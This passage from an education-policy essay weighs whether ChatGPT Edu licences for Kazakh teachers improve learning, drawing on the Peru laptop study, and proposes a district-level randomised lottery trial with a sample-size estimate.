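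Critics can also argue that the money for the licences would do more good if it were spent on something else, such as the AI training that many Kazakh teachers say they want. But Freedom Holding might not have given the same money to anything else. That is a good defence while Freedom Holding pays for the licences, but it becomes weak if the state starts paying for them.

The best-known warning is One Laptop per Child, a project launched in 2005 to give cheap laptops to children in poorer countries. In Peru, the economist Julián Cristia and colleagues compared more than 300 rural primary schools, some of them randomly chosen to receive laptops. The project raised the number of computers from about one for every eight pupils to more than one per pupil. After 15 months, lessons had not changed enough to improve pupils' scores in mathematics and language, though there were some gains in general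 reasoning.

Kazakhstan and India could repeat that mistake if they hand out licences and do nothing more. But the comparison is not entirely fair. ChatGPT licences need no repairs and go mainly to adults who already know how to teach, and a government can stop renewing the licences after a year. A failed software deal would waste much less money than buying laptops that break.

OpenAI's Raghav Gupta largely accepts the critics' standard. He told Dhruvaraj that "the metric that matters" is whether students learn better, not how much AI they use. He also said that access alone does not lead to responsible adoption, and that it was too early to judge the long-term effects of OpenAI's larger university partnerships in India. Whether students learn better is the right test, but OpenAI has not yet applied it in Kazakhstan.

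### How Kazakhstan could find out

Kazakhstan has fewer licences than teachers. Allocating them by lottery would be fair, and would let the Ministry of Education compare teachers who received a licence with those who didn't. Spring 2027, when the first licences may need renewing, would be a good time to start.

1. The ministry selects about 150 districts and arranges a short test of mathematics and reading for a sample of pupils in each.
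2. A public draw divides the districts into three groups of 50. In September 2027, teachers in the first group get ChatGPT Edu and training, and those in the second get the same training but use free tools. The third group carries on as usual.
3. For one school year, teachers record their preparation time in a few randomly chosen weeks. Experts rate samples of their lesson materials without knowing which group they come from.
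4. In May 2028, the pupils take another test without AI and answer questions about their motivation.
5. In September 2028, the remaining districts get whichever version worked better.

Teachers who already use ChatGPT Edu could keep it, as long as the draw spreads them evenly across the groups. Assigning whole districts also limits how much teachers with licences share their worksheets with colleagues in the comparison group.

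A standard formula gives a rough idea of the number of districts needed to compare two groups:

districts ≈ 31 × v ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SDs, and v measures how much districts' average scores vary after allowing for earlier results. The number 31 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Assuming v is 0.033, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 102 districts, or roughly 50 per group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes only a quarter as many, but a study of that size would probably miss an effect as small as the one on motivation in Turkey.

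The researchers should report results separately for Kazakh- and Russian-language schools, and for teachers whose pupils had low scores at the start. An average could hide harm to one of these groups. People from outside OpenAI, Freedom Holding and Bilim Group should run the random draw, publish their plan in advance and control the data.

They would also have to explain the waiting period well. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025) reports that students at a Hungarian university objected so strongly to an AI experiment that they went to the media and eventually to the state secretary for higher education. The organisers had to merge the two groups for the final exam, even though the ethics board and the student council had approved the design. A public lottery with a fixed date for everyone else to get access should cause less resentment, especially since most Kazakh teachers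 have no licence to lose.

Comparing the first two groups would matter most for the budget. If teachers with ChatGPT Edu saved no more time than trained colleagues with free accounts, and their pupils learned no more, data protection would be the remaining reason to renew the licences. Freedom Holding could then buy fewer licences and spend the savings on training.
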